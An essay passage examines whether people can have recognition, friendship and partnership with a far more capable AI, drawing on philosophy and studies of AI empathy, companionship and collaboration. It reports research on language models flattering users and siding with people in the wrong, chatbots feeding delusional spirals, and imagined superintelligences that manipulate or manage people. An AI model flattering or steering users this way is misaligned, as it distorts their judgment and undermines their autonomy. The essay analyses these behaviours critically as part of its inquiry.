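The argument wouldn't apply to a superintelligence with the relevant standing, because the fourth step would be false. If the system could understand Ruth's claims and make its own, she would be right to treat it as a fellow member of the moral community, and might wrong it by refusing to. This would be true even if it ignored her claims, just as a bigot who ignores them is still a member of the moral community. Ruth doesn't demean herself by keeping a promise to him. Self-respect requires her to keep pressing her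 own claims, which she can do while acknowledging his.

The difficult case is a system that is better than us at almost everything but has no moral attitudes. The argument would apply with more force than it does now, because people would have excellent reasons to trust the system's advice and could easily come to think they owed it obedience. Like Incitatus, it would lack moral standing, even with an outstanding record in medicine. People might also find it very hard to distinguish from a system that did have moral standing, since both could say the right things.

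### Does it matter who people think is replying?

Experiments can't settle whether an AI system recognizes anyone, but they can show how people respond to its regard. Many of them measure "feeling heard", which *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) defines as the perception that someone else truly understands your thoughts, feelings and preferences and receives them with attention, empathy and respect. That perception can be wrong, as when someone feels heard by a friend on the phone who has put the receiver down and walked away. The participants were also responding to the chatbots of the past few years, which few of them probably saw as superior beings.

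In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support for people facing verbal harassment, participants felt more heard after replies from language models (average rating 5.43) than after replies from human experts (4.15, d = 0.82) or non-experts (4.39, d = 0.66). Here d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The experts did worse than the non-experts on well-being, perhaps because their tone was less supportive. So expertise alone doesn't make someone better at making people feel heard.

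Researchers separate the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of its source by varying what they tell people about who wrote it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak did this in 2024 with replies from humans and from an AI, some of them mislabeled. According to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the AI's replies generally made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard if they believed an AI had replied. When all the labels were accurate, the two effects canceled out, and people felt equally heard by humans and by the AI.

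*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* gives an idea of how large the label's effect can be. About 350 people rated medical advice under each of three labels: human, AI, or human with AI. They found advice labeled as human more empathic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) than advice labeled as AI, though no easier to understand. They rated advice labeled as human with AI no better than advice labeled as AI alone.

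Rubin and colleagues found something similar in 2025, using only replies written by AI. According to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants rated replies as more empathic when they were labeled as human-written. They rated these replies as less empathic the more they suspected that the supposed human author had used AI to edit them.

That last result suggests that people partly value the effort someone has made for them. A friend who polishes a letter of condolence with a chatbot may still be sorry for your loss, but she has spent less time on you. If this is right, the system's kindness to Ruth would have the same drawback however intelligent the system became, because attending to her takes it almost no effort.

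A more recent experiment found no such penalty. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), about 930 people rated relationship advice written by a human or an AI, with a label that was accurate, inaccurate or neutral. They preferred the AI's advice regardless of the label, for its overall quality and for how much understanding of the person and desire to help it seemed to show. People may be getting used to AI, or many participants may hardly have noticed the label, since 288 of them, nearly a third, failed a check on whether they remembered the task.

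Ratings may also miss part of what people want. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* let participants choose whether a human or an AI would reply to them. They tended to choose the human, even though they rated the AI's empathy higher. Similarly, people can prefer a clumsy letter from their brother to a beautiful one from a stranger without being wrong about which is better written.

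### What flattery does to people

AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with its users or flatters them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on more than 11,000 requests and statements. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than humans did. Two thousand of the cases came from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every one of these cases, but the models took the poster's side 51 percent of the time.

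Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on how flattery affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these quarrels and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight exchanges. The table gives the effect of flattering replies compared with unflattering ones.

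| Experiment | Participants | What else varied | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel | 804 | Warm or machine-like style | Up 62% | Down 28% |
| Imagined quarrel | 801 | Reply labeled human or AI | Up 43% | Down 21% |
| Real conflict | 800 | Nothing | Up 25% | Down 10% |

The effect was smallest for real conflicts, but 25 percent is still a lot for one short conversation. In the second experiment, the label made no significant difference to either result. So people may say they feel less heard by a machine and still let it persuade them that they were right.

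In the same experiment, flattery affected participants more when they thought the adviser was objective. They had formed this opinion themselves, so it may not have caused the difference, but it makes sense that people would believe praise from a judge more readily than praise from a salesman. A superintelligence would presumably have a strong reputation for objectivity, so if it flattered people, it could do more damage than today's chatbots.

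Participants also liked the flattery. A preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) covers two of the three experiments and reports that people rated the flattering replies about 9 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent chose the flattering one as the one they most wanted to keep talking to. In the study's longer experiment, users of the flattering chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives (a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for a neutral one). They were also less satisfied with their real conversations, though they spent no less time with others.

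People seem to experience flattery as respect. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with two flattering ones and one designed to be objective. On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective assistant 3.66 for respect and the most flattering one 4.47. The ordinary assistant scored about as high as the flatterers. On average, participants became slightly more confident with every assistant, but the odds of losing confidence were about five times higher with the objective assistant than with the ordinary one.

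If unearned praise is condescending, the participants gave the highest ratings for respect to assistants that showed them little of it. They may have been rating manners, since an objective assistant can also be cold. Some of those who lost confidence may also have been right to, if they had been wrong about something. A designer who relied on ratings like these would build a system that made Ruth feel respected, but might never find out whether the system respected her.

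Some people do notice when an AI system flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many ChatGPT users considered its flattery irritating and thought it made the answers less credible. Only about 0.26 percent worried that it gave people an inflated view of themselves. This low figure isn't very reassuring, because people who already have an inflated view of themselves are unlikely to complain about it.

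*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations that had gone badly wrong, so its figures don't tell us how chatbots usually behave. In these logs, chatbots credited the user with grand significance in 37.5 percent of their messages and claimed that other people admired the user in 3.6 percent. One told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". A chatbot that credits users with greatness this often is hardly responding to anything about the particular user, so by Laitinen's standard it isn't recognizing them at all.

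### Companions and loneliness

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. In most countries, people with an AI companion most often rated the relationship medium quality, although almost half of those in Australia rated it high quality, compared with 12 percent in Poland. About 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

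Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers say they can't tell why. AI companions might make people lonely, lonely people might turn to AI, or something else might cause both. One possible common cause is the lack of a trusted adult outside the family, since young people in the survey without one were more likely to have no friendships of any kind.

Experiments can give better evidence because researchers decide who uses AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became a little less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They also met more people in person and spent more time socializing, and they were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using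 AI.

This is causal evidence, but not about AI companions, since more than 84 percent of the participants used AI mostly for productivity. The effect on loneliness was small and could have come partly from taking part in an experiment about giving something up. Still, participants said they had asked other people for help with things they would otherwise have given to the AI, which is a believable mechanism for the effect.

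Asking someone for help is a modest form of recognition, because it treats them as someone who knows or can do something. If a neighbor wants to know who kept the top lock in 1950, he can call Ruth or ask the AI system. The system will probably answer faster, and it may praise her book the next time she uses it, but if he asks the system, Ruth misses the recognition of being asked by her neighbor.

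## Can there be friendship across so large a gap?

The neighbor who asks Ruth about the top lock may also be her friend. Friends care about each other, which is different from admiring her book or respecting her rights. Aristotle, whose account of friendship most later philosophers start from, thought nobody could be friends with a god.

### How far apart friends can be

In Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle accepts that unequal people can be friends, such as a father and son or a ruler and subject. They don't get the same things from each other, and they shouldn't expect to. The better or more useful friend should receive more love than he gives, and when both love in proportion to merit, "a kind of equality arises".

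Proportional affection can make up for a moderate inequality between friends but not an enormous one. Aristotle says that in justice, proportion to merit comes first, so a just distribution can be very unequal, whereas in friendship, equal amounts come first and proportion to merit second. He gives no numbers, but if a god had a million times Ruth's merit, the affection it should have for her in proportion would be close to nothing.

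Aristotle says the distance that rules out friendship can be in virtue, vice, wealth "or anything else". Gods are the clearest case because they surpass us in every good thing. But he also says that people far below a king don't expect to be his friends. A king may be no wiser than his groom, so ability isn't the only kind of distance that matters. Aristotle thinks nobody can say exactly where friendship stops being possible. Friends can become very unequal and remain friends, but not if one of them is as far above the other as a god.

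In *Can Confucians Have Friends?*, Adamson finds the argument plausible because it is hard to be friends with a boss or a teacher in quite the way one is with a peer. He suggests that between friends, "what I am to you is exactly what you are to me." This is stricter than Aristotle's view, which allows friendship between a father and son even though a father isn't to his son what his son is to him.

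### Aquinas on sharing happiness

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas took most of his theory of friendship from Aristotle, but he also had to explain why Jesus, in John's Gospel, calls his disciples friends and no longer servants. His answer, from the *Summa Theologiae*, appears in Aquinas.cc's *Charity, Considered in Itself*. He holds that friends must love each other and wish each other good, and that their goodwill must rest on a *communicatio*, something they share. Aquinas argues that God shares his own happiness with human beings, and that a friendship can rest on this.

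Aquinas says that the superior can let the inferior into part of his own life, without claiming that the distance between them is smaller than Aristotle thought. One objection is that friends live together, whereas God and the angels don't live with us. Aquinas replies that we have some fellowship with them in the life of the mind, though none in our bodily life, and that it will be complete only in heaven. *A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* points out that he never explained in detail how such a friendship works. It interprets the friendship as involving deification, in which a person comes to share in God's own nature.

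Aquinas also insists that the human has to do some of the loving. The earlier theologian Peter Lombard held that the love of God in a person's soul is the Holy Spirit itself. Aquinas objects that the person would then be like a body pushed by something else, whereas love has to be an act of one's own will. God can give people a disposition that makes loving him easy and pleasant, but they must still do it themselves.

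To share in this sense, a superintelligence would need some happiness to share, so it would have to be able to feel something. Cures and money wouldn't be enough, because a benefactor can give those without letting anyone into its life. Even if the superintelligence could feel, it might take most of its pleasure in mathematics that no human could follow. It could then tell Ruth about this pleasure, but she couldn't join in.

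But the superintelligence might also enjoy old ledgers. If it and Ruth spent an evening wondering why a lock-keeper had recorded the same barge twice, they would share something, even if it noticed forty details that she missed. The evening might be a much smaller part of its life than of hers.

Aquinas's point about the will matters here too. A system that could predict Ruth very well might make her fond of it by choosing every word for that effect, and her fondness would then be more the system's doing than her own.

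### The king and the maiden

In *The God as Teacher and Saviour*, a chapter of his *Philosophical Fragments* (1844), Kierkegaard considers the problem from the superior's side. A king loves a humble maiden. Nobody would dare oppose the marriage, but he worries that she will never be confident enough to forget that he is a king and she was a humble maiden. If she can't forget it, she would have been happier in her cottage with an equal. Any courtier would tell him he was doing her a favor she could never repay, and the king would have that courtier executed for treason against her.

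Kierkegaard says the deepest unhappiness in love comes when two people can't understand each other, and that the superior one bears most of it, because only he understands the misunderstanding.

The king could raise the maiden to his own level, and she might be delighted, but Kierkegaard thinks she would be deceived. He compares her to a lily that believes God loves it for its fine clothes, and so no longer dares to lift its head. He says that love "does not alter the beloved, it alters itself".

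A superintelligence might raise Ruth much further than a king could, by enhancing her mind until she could follow its mathematics. If she wanted this for her own reasons, Kierkegaard's objection wouldn't be decisive, since people take evening classes to keep up with a husband or wife and we don't usually think they are deceived. Aristotle raises a harder problem. He asks whether we really wish our friends the greatest goods, since becoming a god would be one of them and would end the friendship. He answers that we wish a friend what is good for him as a human. An enhancement big enough to close the gap might produce someone who remembered being Ruth but no longer found her book interesting.

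The king could instead dazzle the maiden by arriving at her cottage in all his splendor, so that she forgot herself in admiration. This might satisfy her but not him, because he wanted to glorify her rather than himself. A superintelligence might dazzle people without trying. If it cured Ruth's pneumonia in the morning and answered all her questions about canals in the afternoon, she could easily come to worship it, and preventing this would take some effort.

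The remaining option is for the king to come down to her level. He could put on a beggar's cloak, but Kierkegaard says it would flutter loosely about him and give him away. Even if she never noticed, he would be deceiving her, because she would love a beggar who didn't exist, and he would know it.

An AI system could manage the disguise much better. It could call itself Dave, make spelling mistakes and complain of back pain. Ruth might be more at ease with Dave than with anything that had cured her pneumonia. But if she found out, she would have to wonder which of his remarks he had meant. The system could instead adjust to her without deceiving her. A father racing his small daughter deceives her if he secretly slows down, but not if he hops on one leg. Similarly, the system can use short words and leave out the mathematics, as long as it doesn't pretend not to understand any.

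Kierkegaard thinks only God can really descend to a lesser being's level. In his telling, God actually becomes a servant, who goes hungry and dies, rather than disguising himself as one. A superintelligence might try this by running a smaller version of itself with roughly Ruth's abilities. But then her friend would be the smaller system, just as someone who befriends the king's brother hasn't befriended the king. And if the smaller system could call on the larger one at any time, it would be closer to a king disguised as a beggar, with guards around the corner.

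A superintelligence might also have nothing to lose. Yi Ng (2025), in *The Asymmetrical Friend*, argues that trust between friends is precious because they risk being hurt. People have reputations and feelings that others can damage, and they will die, whereas an AI has no body, ego or life to lose. This seems right about present systems. But anyone who cares about Ruth has something to lose, because she is going to die. If a superintelligence cared about her, it would be vulnerable in at least that way, however well protected its computers were.

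Kierkegaard also describes a more modest relationship, between Socrates and his pupils. His Socrates thinks he owes them as much as they owe him, and laughs at an admirer who wants to idolize him. He aims to help the pupil become "sufficient to himself". Kierkegaard calls this the highest relation possible between human beings, but he thinks it is too little for God, to whom the learner owes everything. Ruth doesn't owe a superintelligence everything, so Socrates may be a better model for the superintelligence than the king is.

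### Friends with very different abilities

Kierkegaard assumes that only equals can understand each other. Some friendships make this doubtful, at least if he means equals in ability.

In *Receiving the Gift of Friendship* (2008), the Dutch theologian Hans Reinders says that people with profound intellectual disabilities, some of whom can't speak or make plans, need others to include them in their lives "not just by natural necessity but by choice". Steele, reviewing the book, retells the story of Oliver, who was severely brain-damaged and completely helpless. When Oliver's brother, a teacher, described him to a class, a student said Oliver must have been a vegetable. The brother answered that one could call him that, but "we just called him Oliver".

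Reinders also met a woman called Kelly in a group home, where people talked to her as if she understood them. He admired this but wondered whether it made sense. His answer is that people's worth doesn't depend on their capacities, because God has befriended all of them. Disabled Christianity's *Friendship and change* (2009) quotes his conclusion that everyone is therefore worthy of being chosen as a friend. This account of where worth comes from faces much the same difficulties as Wolterstorff's argument. But Oliver's family loved him whether or not the theology is right. It is harder to say that they were *friends*, since Aquinas says friendship requires mutual love and nobody could be sure what Oliver felt.

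The evidence of mutual friendship is better where the disability is less severe. Church Life Journal's *To Be Befriended* draws on the anthropologist Patrick McKearney, who spent fifteen months in an English home run by L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. An assistant called Maria had to bathe Sarah, who couldn't speak, without knowing how. Sarah sat patiently while Maria worked it out, then looked her in the eye and laughed at her. Maria often retold the story to Sarah. Sarah had formed an opinion of Maria, and Maria had accepted it, although Maria was far more capable at most things.

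*Supportive Relationships in Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports something similar about autistic people and those who support them. Many participants said that the autistic person gave them more than they could return, even though the supporter seemed to get nothing from the relationship. What they received was different in kind from what they gave. This is what Aristotle would expect of a good friendship between unequals.

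Many people count their dogs as friends. Aquinas thought it absurd to speak of friendship with a horse, because he thought we want a horse's good only for our own sake. But some people keep paying to look after an old horse that nobody can ride. A dog also seems fond of its owner, and they enjoy the same walk, even though the dog understands very little of the owner's life.

So friends need not be equal in ability. But the friends in these examples share a lot that Ruth and a superintelligence wouldn't. Maria and Sarah live in the same house, eat the same meals and are both getting older, and even a dog gets cold and tired, as people do.

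### The view from below

Most of these stories are also told by the more capable friend. *To Be Befriended* relies heavily on L'Arche's founder, Jean Vanier, who wrote movingly about his friendships with disabled people. An inquiry later found that he had sexually abused women, which is a good reason not to rely on a powerful man's account of how mutual his relationships are. Humans would be the less capable friend in a friendship with a superintelligence, so we should ask how the less capable friend sees such relationships.

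Friendships often look more fragile when one friend depends on the other for care. *The care receivers perspective* reports that people who depend on care find it hard to ask their friends for help, because they think it threatens the friendship. A young woman with psychiatric problems said that if a friend took over as her carer, "it is no longer an equal friendship". A man of 38 was ashamed that other people had to take him by the hand. Both were troubled by depending on people without being able to give as much in return, and they need not have been less intelligent than their friends to feel this way.

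People with intellectual disabilities also seem to find many of their friends among their peers. *Mid-life social participation in people with intellectual disability* cites a study of 753 adults, only about half of whom had a best friend. Of those best friends, 63.7 percent also had an intellectual disability and 15.8 percent were staff members. In another study the paper cites, people felt more able to form "true friendships" with others who shared their identity. These findings must partly reflect whom people get to meet, and they don't show that friendships with staff are false. But they suggest that most people wouldn't choose to be the less capable friend if they could have only one kind of friend.

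A dog presumably doesn't mind that its owner is cleverer. Ruth would know that the system was cleverer, so her position would be closer to the young woman's than to the dog's. She wouldn't have to worry about wearing the system out, as she might with a human friend. But she would have fewer ways to make the friendship more equal, because it is hard to give anything to a system that needs nothing.

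### Can people be friends with today's chatbots?

Philosophers already disagree about whether an AI system can be a friend. In *Can we be friends with AI?*, Munn and Weijers (2023) take the most generous view, that friendship requires only that most of the interactions are rewarding and that each side has positive intentions toward the other. They don't think feelings are necessary. They point out that a stoic friend may help you through grief better than one who is overcome by it, and that people with depersonalization disorder can act as good friends even though they may be unable to feel affection.

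Munn and Weijers think that some people probably have friendships with AI already. They note that customers of the companion app Replika keep paying for it for years, and they take this as a sign that the interactions are rewarding. But people also keep paying for addictive products such as cigarettes. Munn and Weijers also suggest that programmers can give an AI system positive intentions simply by making the user's well-being one of its goals.

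Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, replies that this definition is too broad. A nurse can wish us well and be good company without being our friend. On this view, we value a friend's intentions partly because the friend has singled us out and given us a special place in their world.

Klingsheim (2025), in *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, argues that present AI systems can't be our friends because they have no caring attitudes. The philosopher John Danaher holds that consistent friendly behavior is enough, since behavior is all we normally go by when we judge whether two humans are friends. Klingsheim replies that he confuses our evidence for friendship with friendship itself. In her example, Ala behaves exactly as a friend would toward Pia, but only because Pia has high social status, so Pia has good evidence of a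 friendship that doesn't exist.

Lott and Hasselberger (2025) raise another problem in *With Friends Like These*. They argue that you can't be a friend *to* a chatbot, because friends care about each other's good for its own sake and a chatbot has no good of its own. In their example, a car and a camel can both be in good or bad condition, but what counts as good for a car depends on what people want cars for, whereas a camel's own activity aims at its health. They also imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot that helps therapists practice by sounding utterly miserable. Lamentbot is working as intended when it sounds despairing, so a user who felt sorry for it and tried to cheer it up would have mistaken the character it portrays for someone whose life was going badly.

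The American philosopher Valerie Tiberius takes a middle position. In *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* (Sventek), she defines an ideal friendship as a close, enjoyable relationship with shared activities, between people who care about each other for their own sake. Chatbots can't be ideal friends because they can't care about us "at this point". But few human friendships are ideal either, and a chatbot can be fun, give good advice or help someone get better at talking to people. According to Open Forum's *Artificially yours…*, a review of her 2026 book, Tiberius also values the "friction" of sometimes difficult friends because it exercises our tolerance. She also distinguishes being loved from feeling loved.

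Tiberius seems right that present chatbots can supply some of what friends supply without being friends. Two of the main reasons they aren't friends are that they don't care about us and that they have no good of their own. Neither reason would apply to a superintelligence that really cared about Ruth and had a life that could go well or badly. Lott and Hasselberger explicitly limit their argument to existing systems, and Klingsheim allows that the lack of caring attitudes may be temporary.

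### If the system really cared

Klingsheim thinks the friendship would be compromised even then. A being that could form attachments of its own would be a person, or very like one. If companies made and sold such beings for people to use, the beings would be slaves, and a slave and an owner can have at best a badly damaged friendship. In her example, Anya buys an AI called Em for company. Em grows fond of Anya, and Anya likes Em, but she decides to sell Em because she wants a new car. The sale looks sinister because of the same abilities that make Em capable of friendship.

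Some Romans saw the difficulty too. When Cicero freed his secretary Tiro, Cicero's brother wrote that he was delighted Cicero would rather have Tiro as a friend than a slave.

This objection is strong, but it depends on ownership, not on anything about AI as such. It would apply to a superintelligence that a company owned and rented out. Klingsheim adds that companies have a reason to make their systems monopolize people's time, as a jealous friend does, and a system that cared about Ruth might still have to follow instructions to do that. If nobody owned the superintelligence, it wouldn't be anyone's slave, but the two would still be unequal in power, and Ruth might be the one whose future depended on the other's plans.

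Open Forum reports that Tiberius thinks even conscious machines would be so alien that we and they almost certainly couldn't care about and recognize each other. Kirkus Reviews' *Artificially Yours* adds that she sees no reason to trust that an AI left to learn on its own will learn what we want it to. That is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would care about us, but not an objection to friendship with one that did.

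Alienness is mostly a problem for Ruth. A superintelligence might understand a good deal about human life from what people have written, but Ruth would have little idea what its life was like. So she might not know what to wish for it, such as whether it would be good for it to run faster or have a thousand copies. Still, the L'Arche assistants came to care about people whose experience they found very hard to imagine. Ruth could also ask the system what it wanted, which nobody can do with a dog.

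It is less clear that the system could single Ruth out. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a man falls in love with an AI and is devastated to learn that it is talking to 8,316 other people and in love with 641 of them. The AI insists that it doesn't love him any less. It could be telling the truth, since parents don't love their first child less when they have a second. The system could also have a history with Ruth that it has with nobody else, including the evening with the ledgers. But if it would have befriended anyone who had opened the same app, it hasn't *chosen* her, and many people want their friends to have chosen them.

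Another objection, from Aristotle, is that the gap is too large for friendship. Munn and Weijers give two answers to the worry about inequality. The first is that people already have valuable friendships with cognitively disabled people and with dogs. This is the better answer, but it deals only with distance in ability. The second is that future AI systems will plausibly be at least our equals in knowledge and in understanding emotions. This works only against someone who thinks AI is beneath us. Aristotle's objection is about distance, so it applies to a system far above us as much as to one far below.

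Distance in power is harder to overcome. Henry VIII once walked in Thomas More's garden for an hour with his arm around More's neck. When More's son-in-law congratulated him, More replied that if his head could win the king a castle in France, he would lose it. The king may well have been fond of him, and More may have been fond of the king. But More could never safely forget what the king was able to do, and in 1535 Henry had him beheaded. Kierkegaard's king had the same fear as the powerful one, that the maiden would never be able to forget who he was.

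Tiberius (2026), in *Artificially yours*, concludes that relationships even with advanced AI are highly unlikely to be good in all the ways that human friendships are. That seems right, because Ruth and a superintelligence couldn't grow old together or play exactly the same role in each other's lives. But they might still have an unequal friendship of the kind Aristotle allowed between a parent and a child, in which each cares about the other and they enjoy some of the same things. The system would have to be open about how different it was and leave Ruth's affection up to her. She would also have to be able to send it away without risking her pension or her medicine, whereas Thomas More could not safely have asked the king to leave his garden.

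## Can there be partnership when one side is far more capable?

People can work well together without being friends. Suppose Ruth and the system start a second book about the canal. She chooses the subjects, it reads ten thousand documents overnight, and they argue about the chapters. Whether they are partners depends on what doing something together requires.

### Duets and walks

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of cooperation in his 1992 article "Shared Cooperative Activity". When two people sing a duet, each adjusts to the other and knows that the other is trying to do the same, which Bratman calls mutual responsiveness. Each is also committed to the duet, even if one loves the song and the other only wants the fee. And each is ready to support the other, perhaps by humming a note if the other loses her place.

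A superintelligence could be as committed to the book as Ruth is, but Bratman also requires each side to want the other's intentions to play a part in what they do together. If a man intends to go to New York with his neighbor and gets him there by locking him in the trunk of his car, they travel together without cooperating. The system would be doing something similar, though without force, if it decided what the book should say and then steered Ruth into writing it.

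Mutual support only requires each side to be willing to help where the other needs it. A page-turner at a recital helps the pianist even if she can't play any of the sonata herself. Similarly, Ruth might help a superintelligence by telephoning a lock-keeper's daughter who refuses to talk to a machine.

Mutual responsiveness is the hardest of Bratman's requirements to meet, because the system is so fast. It might draft and discard forty versions of a chapter while Ruth is having breakfast. If they agreed on a plan beforehand and then carried out their parts without adjusting to each other, Bratman would call it "prepackaged cooperation", which he thinks falls short of fully shared activity. The system could stop at agreed points and wait for her, but it would lose a lot of working time, so it would need some reason to think her answers were worth waiting for.

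The British philosopher Margaret Gilbert puts more weight on what people who act together owe each other. In "Walking Together" (1990), she imagines Jack and Sue out for a walk. If Jack draws ahead, Sue can tell him off, and if he turns for home without a word, she has a complaint against him. Gilbert's explanation is that Jack and Sue each openly showed they were ready to walk with the other, and together they created a joint commitment that neither may end alone. Each can therefore rebuke the other for not keeping to it. This authority is close to Darwall's second-personal authority, except that Sue has it as Jack's companion on this walk.

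Greater ability doesn't prevent a joint commitment. A marathon runner who takes his grandmother for a walk owes her his company as much as he would owe another runner. Jack is able to walk off at any time but is still committed to the walk, so the system's ability to abandon the book wouldn't show that it was entitled to. But if it did abandon the book, Ruth might be able to do nothing except complain, unless the system had somehow bound itself.

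The commitment would bind Ruth too. People may be wise to insist on being able to switch off an AI system whenever they like, but Gilbert's walkers don't have that right over each other. Partners can agree in advance that either may stop, as many business partners do, but then the system could stop too.

(Gilbert thinks that even an agreement made under threat creates a joint commitment. So two parties can be partners in her sense on terms that are thoroughly unfair.)

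### What the weaker side can still sell

A far more capable being might see no reason to enter such a commitment. Economists argue that it could still gain by dealing with someone worse than it is at everything. Their well-known argument relies on comparative advantage, an idea the English economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. The gain depends on how much each side gives up to make something, and the less capable side may give up less.

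Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 1,000 proofs or 100 reports, and a human can produce 2 proofs or 1 report. The AI is 500 times better at proofs and 100 times better at reports. But each report costs the AI ten proofs it could have produced instead, whereas it costs the human only two. If the human writes a report and sells it to the AI for five proofs, an hour's work comes out like this:

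| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 990 proofs and 1 report | 995 proofs and 1 report |
| Human | 2 proofs | 5 proofs |

Both are better off, and they would be at any exchange rate between two and ten proofs. But the AI gains only five proofs, which it could produce in 18 seconds. If it needs more than about 29 seconds to explain the job and check the report, it loses more than the eight proofs the two sides gain in total, and no exchange rate can leave both better off.

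The example also assumes that the AI's time is scarce. It gives up ten proofs to write a report only because it can't do both at once. Suppose it can run another copy of itself for a dollar an hour. The copy writes a hundred reports in that hour, so each one costs a cent, and the original carries on with its proofs. The AI will then pay the human at most a cent for the hour she spends writing a report. They could still agree on half a cent, but sending her the instructions would probably cost more than the AI would save, and she couldn't live on that pay anyway.

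Copies of the AI need chips and electricity, so the AI's time will keep some value while those are scarce. But people also need land and energy, which the AI could use to run more copies. Horses could still pull a plow after tractors arrived, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on.

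### Why people don't trade with ants

Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do many jobs we would happily pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or keeping other insects off crops. We can't get this work by killing them, and paying them would be cheap, since a whole colony eats only a few dollars' worth of sugar a day. Grace is responding to a saying common among people who expect a superintelligence to ignore or destroy us, that we don't trade with ants. In Grace's view, the saying wrongly suggests that ants have nothing we want, and that we could simply take it if they did.

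Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return, and they may not have the memory to keep a bargain. If we could tell them that leaving the kitchen would get them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. A superintelligence could talk to us easily, so our failure to trade with ants is weak evidence that it wouldn't trade with us.

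Grace concedes that ants can do things we can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything we can. She expects this to take time, and thinks people might still be useful in some niches even after AI becomes very powerful. That may be right, but if copies of AI systems are cheap, work in those niches could pay very little.

A more serious objection is that communication doesn't stop a stronger party from taking what it wants. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there a few years later, and in 1877 Congress took the land. The two sides had interpreters and had negotiated at length, but the government wanted the land more than anything the Sioux could do for it. Grace's argument works best for labor, which is harder to take than land or metal, but a master like the one Fanon describes takes labor by force too.

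People also get useful work from insects without bargaining with them. Every February, beekeepers truck hives to California's almond orchards to pollinate the trees, and they give the bees food and shelter without needing their agreement. A system that understood people as well as beekeepers understand bees might prefer to arrange people's surroundings so that they did what it wanted. Unlike beekeepers, it could negotiate, but it might find managing people easier.

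### Alpöge and Claude

People already work with AI systems that are better than them at part of the job. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, instead of an ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

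Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's description of the work and notes that his timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16. The table follows Alpöge's account.

| Stage | Alpöge | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Had planned to work on it since he was a student | No part |
| Finding an approach | Set out to combine two ideas from a simpler problem, and steered the work to a similar situation where they might apply | Explored the mathematics with him |
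| Turning the approach into a proof | Watched with growing amazement | Suggested a crucial step and supplied technical knowledge that he lacked |
| Writing the proof in Lean | Worked with Claude | Worked with Alpöge |
| Explaining the proof | Intends to master it and write it up properly | Produced a huge draft that he considered unreadable |

Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He works for the company that sells Claude, so he has a reason to be generous to it. But he also had a strong reason to claim as much credit as he honestly could for such a famous mathematical result.

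Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI couldn't have done this on its own, and that Alpöge drove the process. Some evidence supports this. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Quanta Magazine contrasted his months of guided work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Anthropic also describes an earlier attempt in which Claude was asked about the Riemann hypothesis and failed to prove it, but found a different result about the same function, which Alpöge and a colleague examined only afterwards. This evidence doesn't show how long guidance like his will matter, since a later model might also find the approach.

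Alpöge and Claude started out as good partners in Bratman's sense, or close to it. Alpöge responded to what Claude found, Claude responded to his suggestions, and each supplied what the other lacked. Near the end, Alpöge could still tell that the work was going well, but he had much less to add and relied on Claude's cues to follow it.

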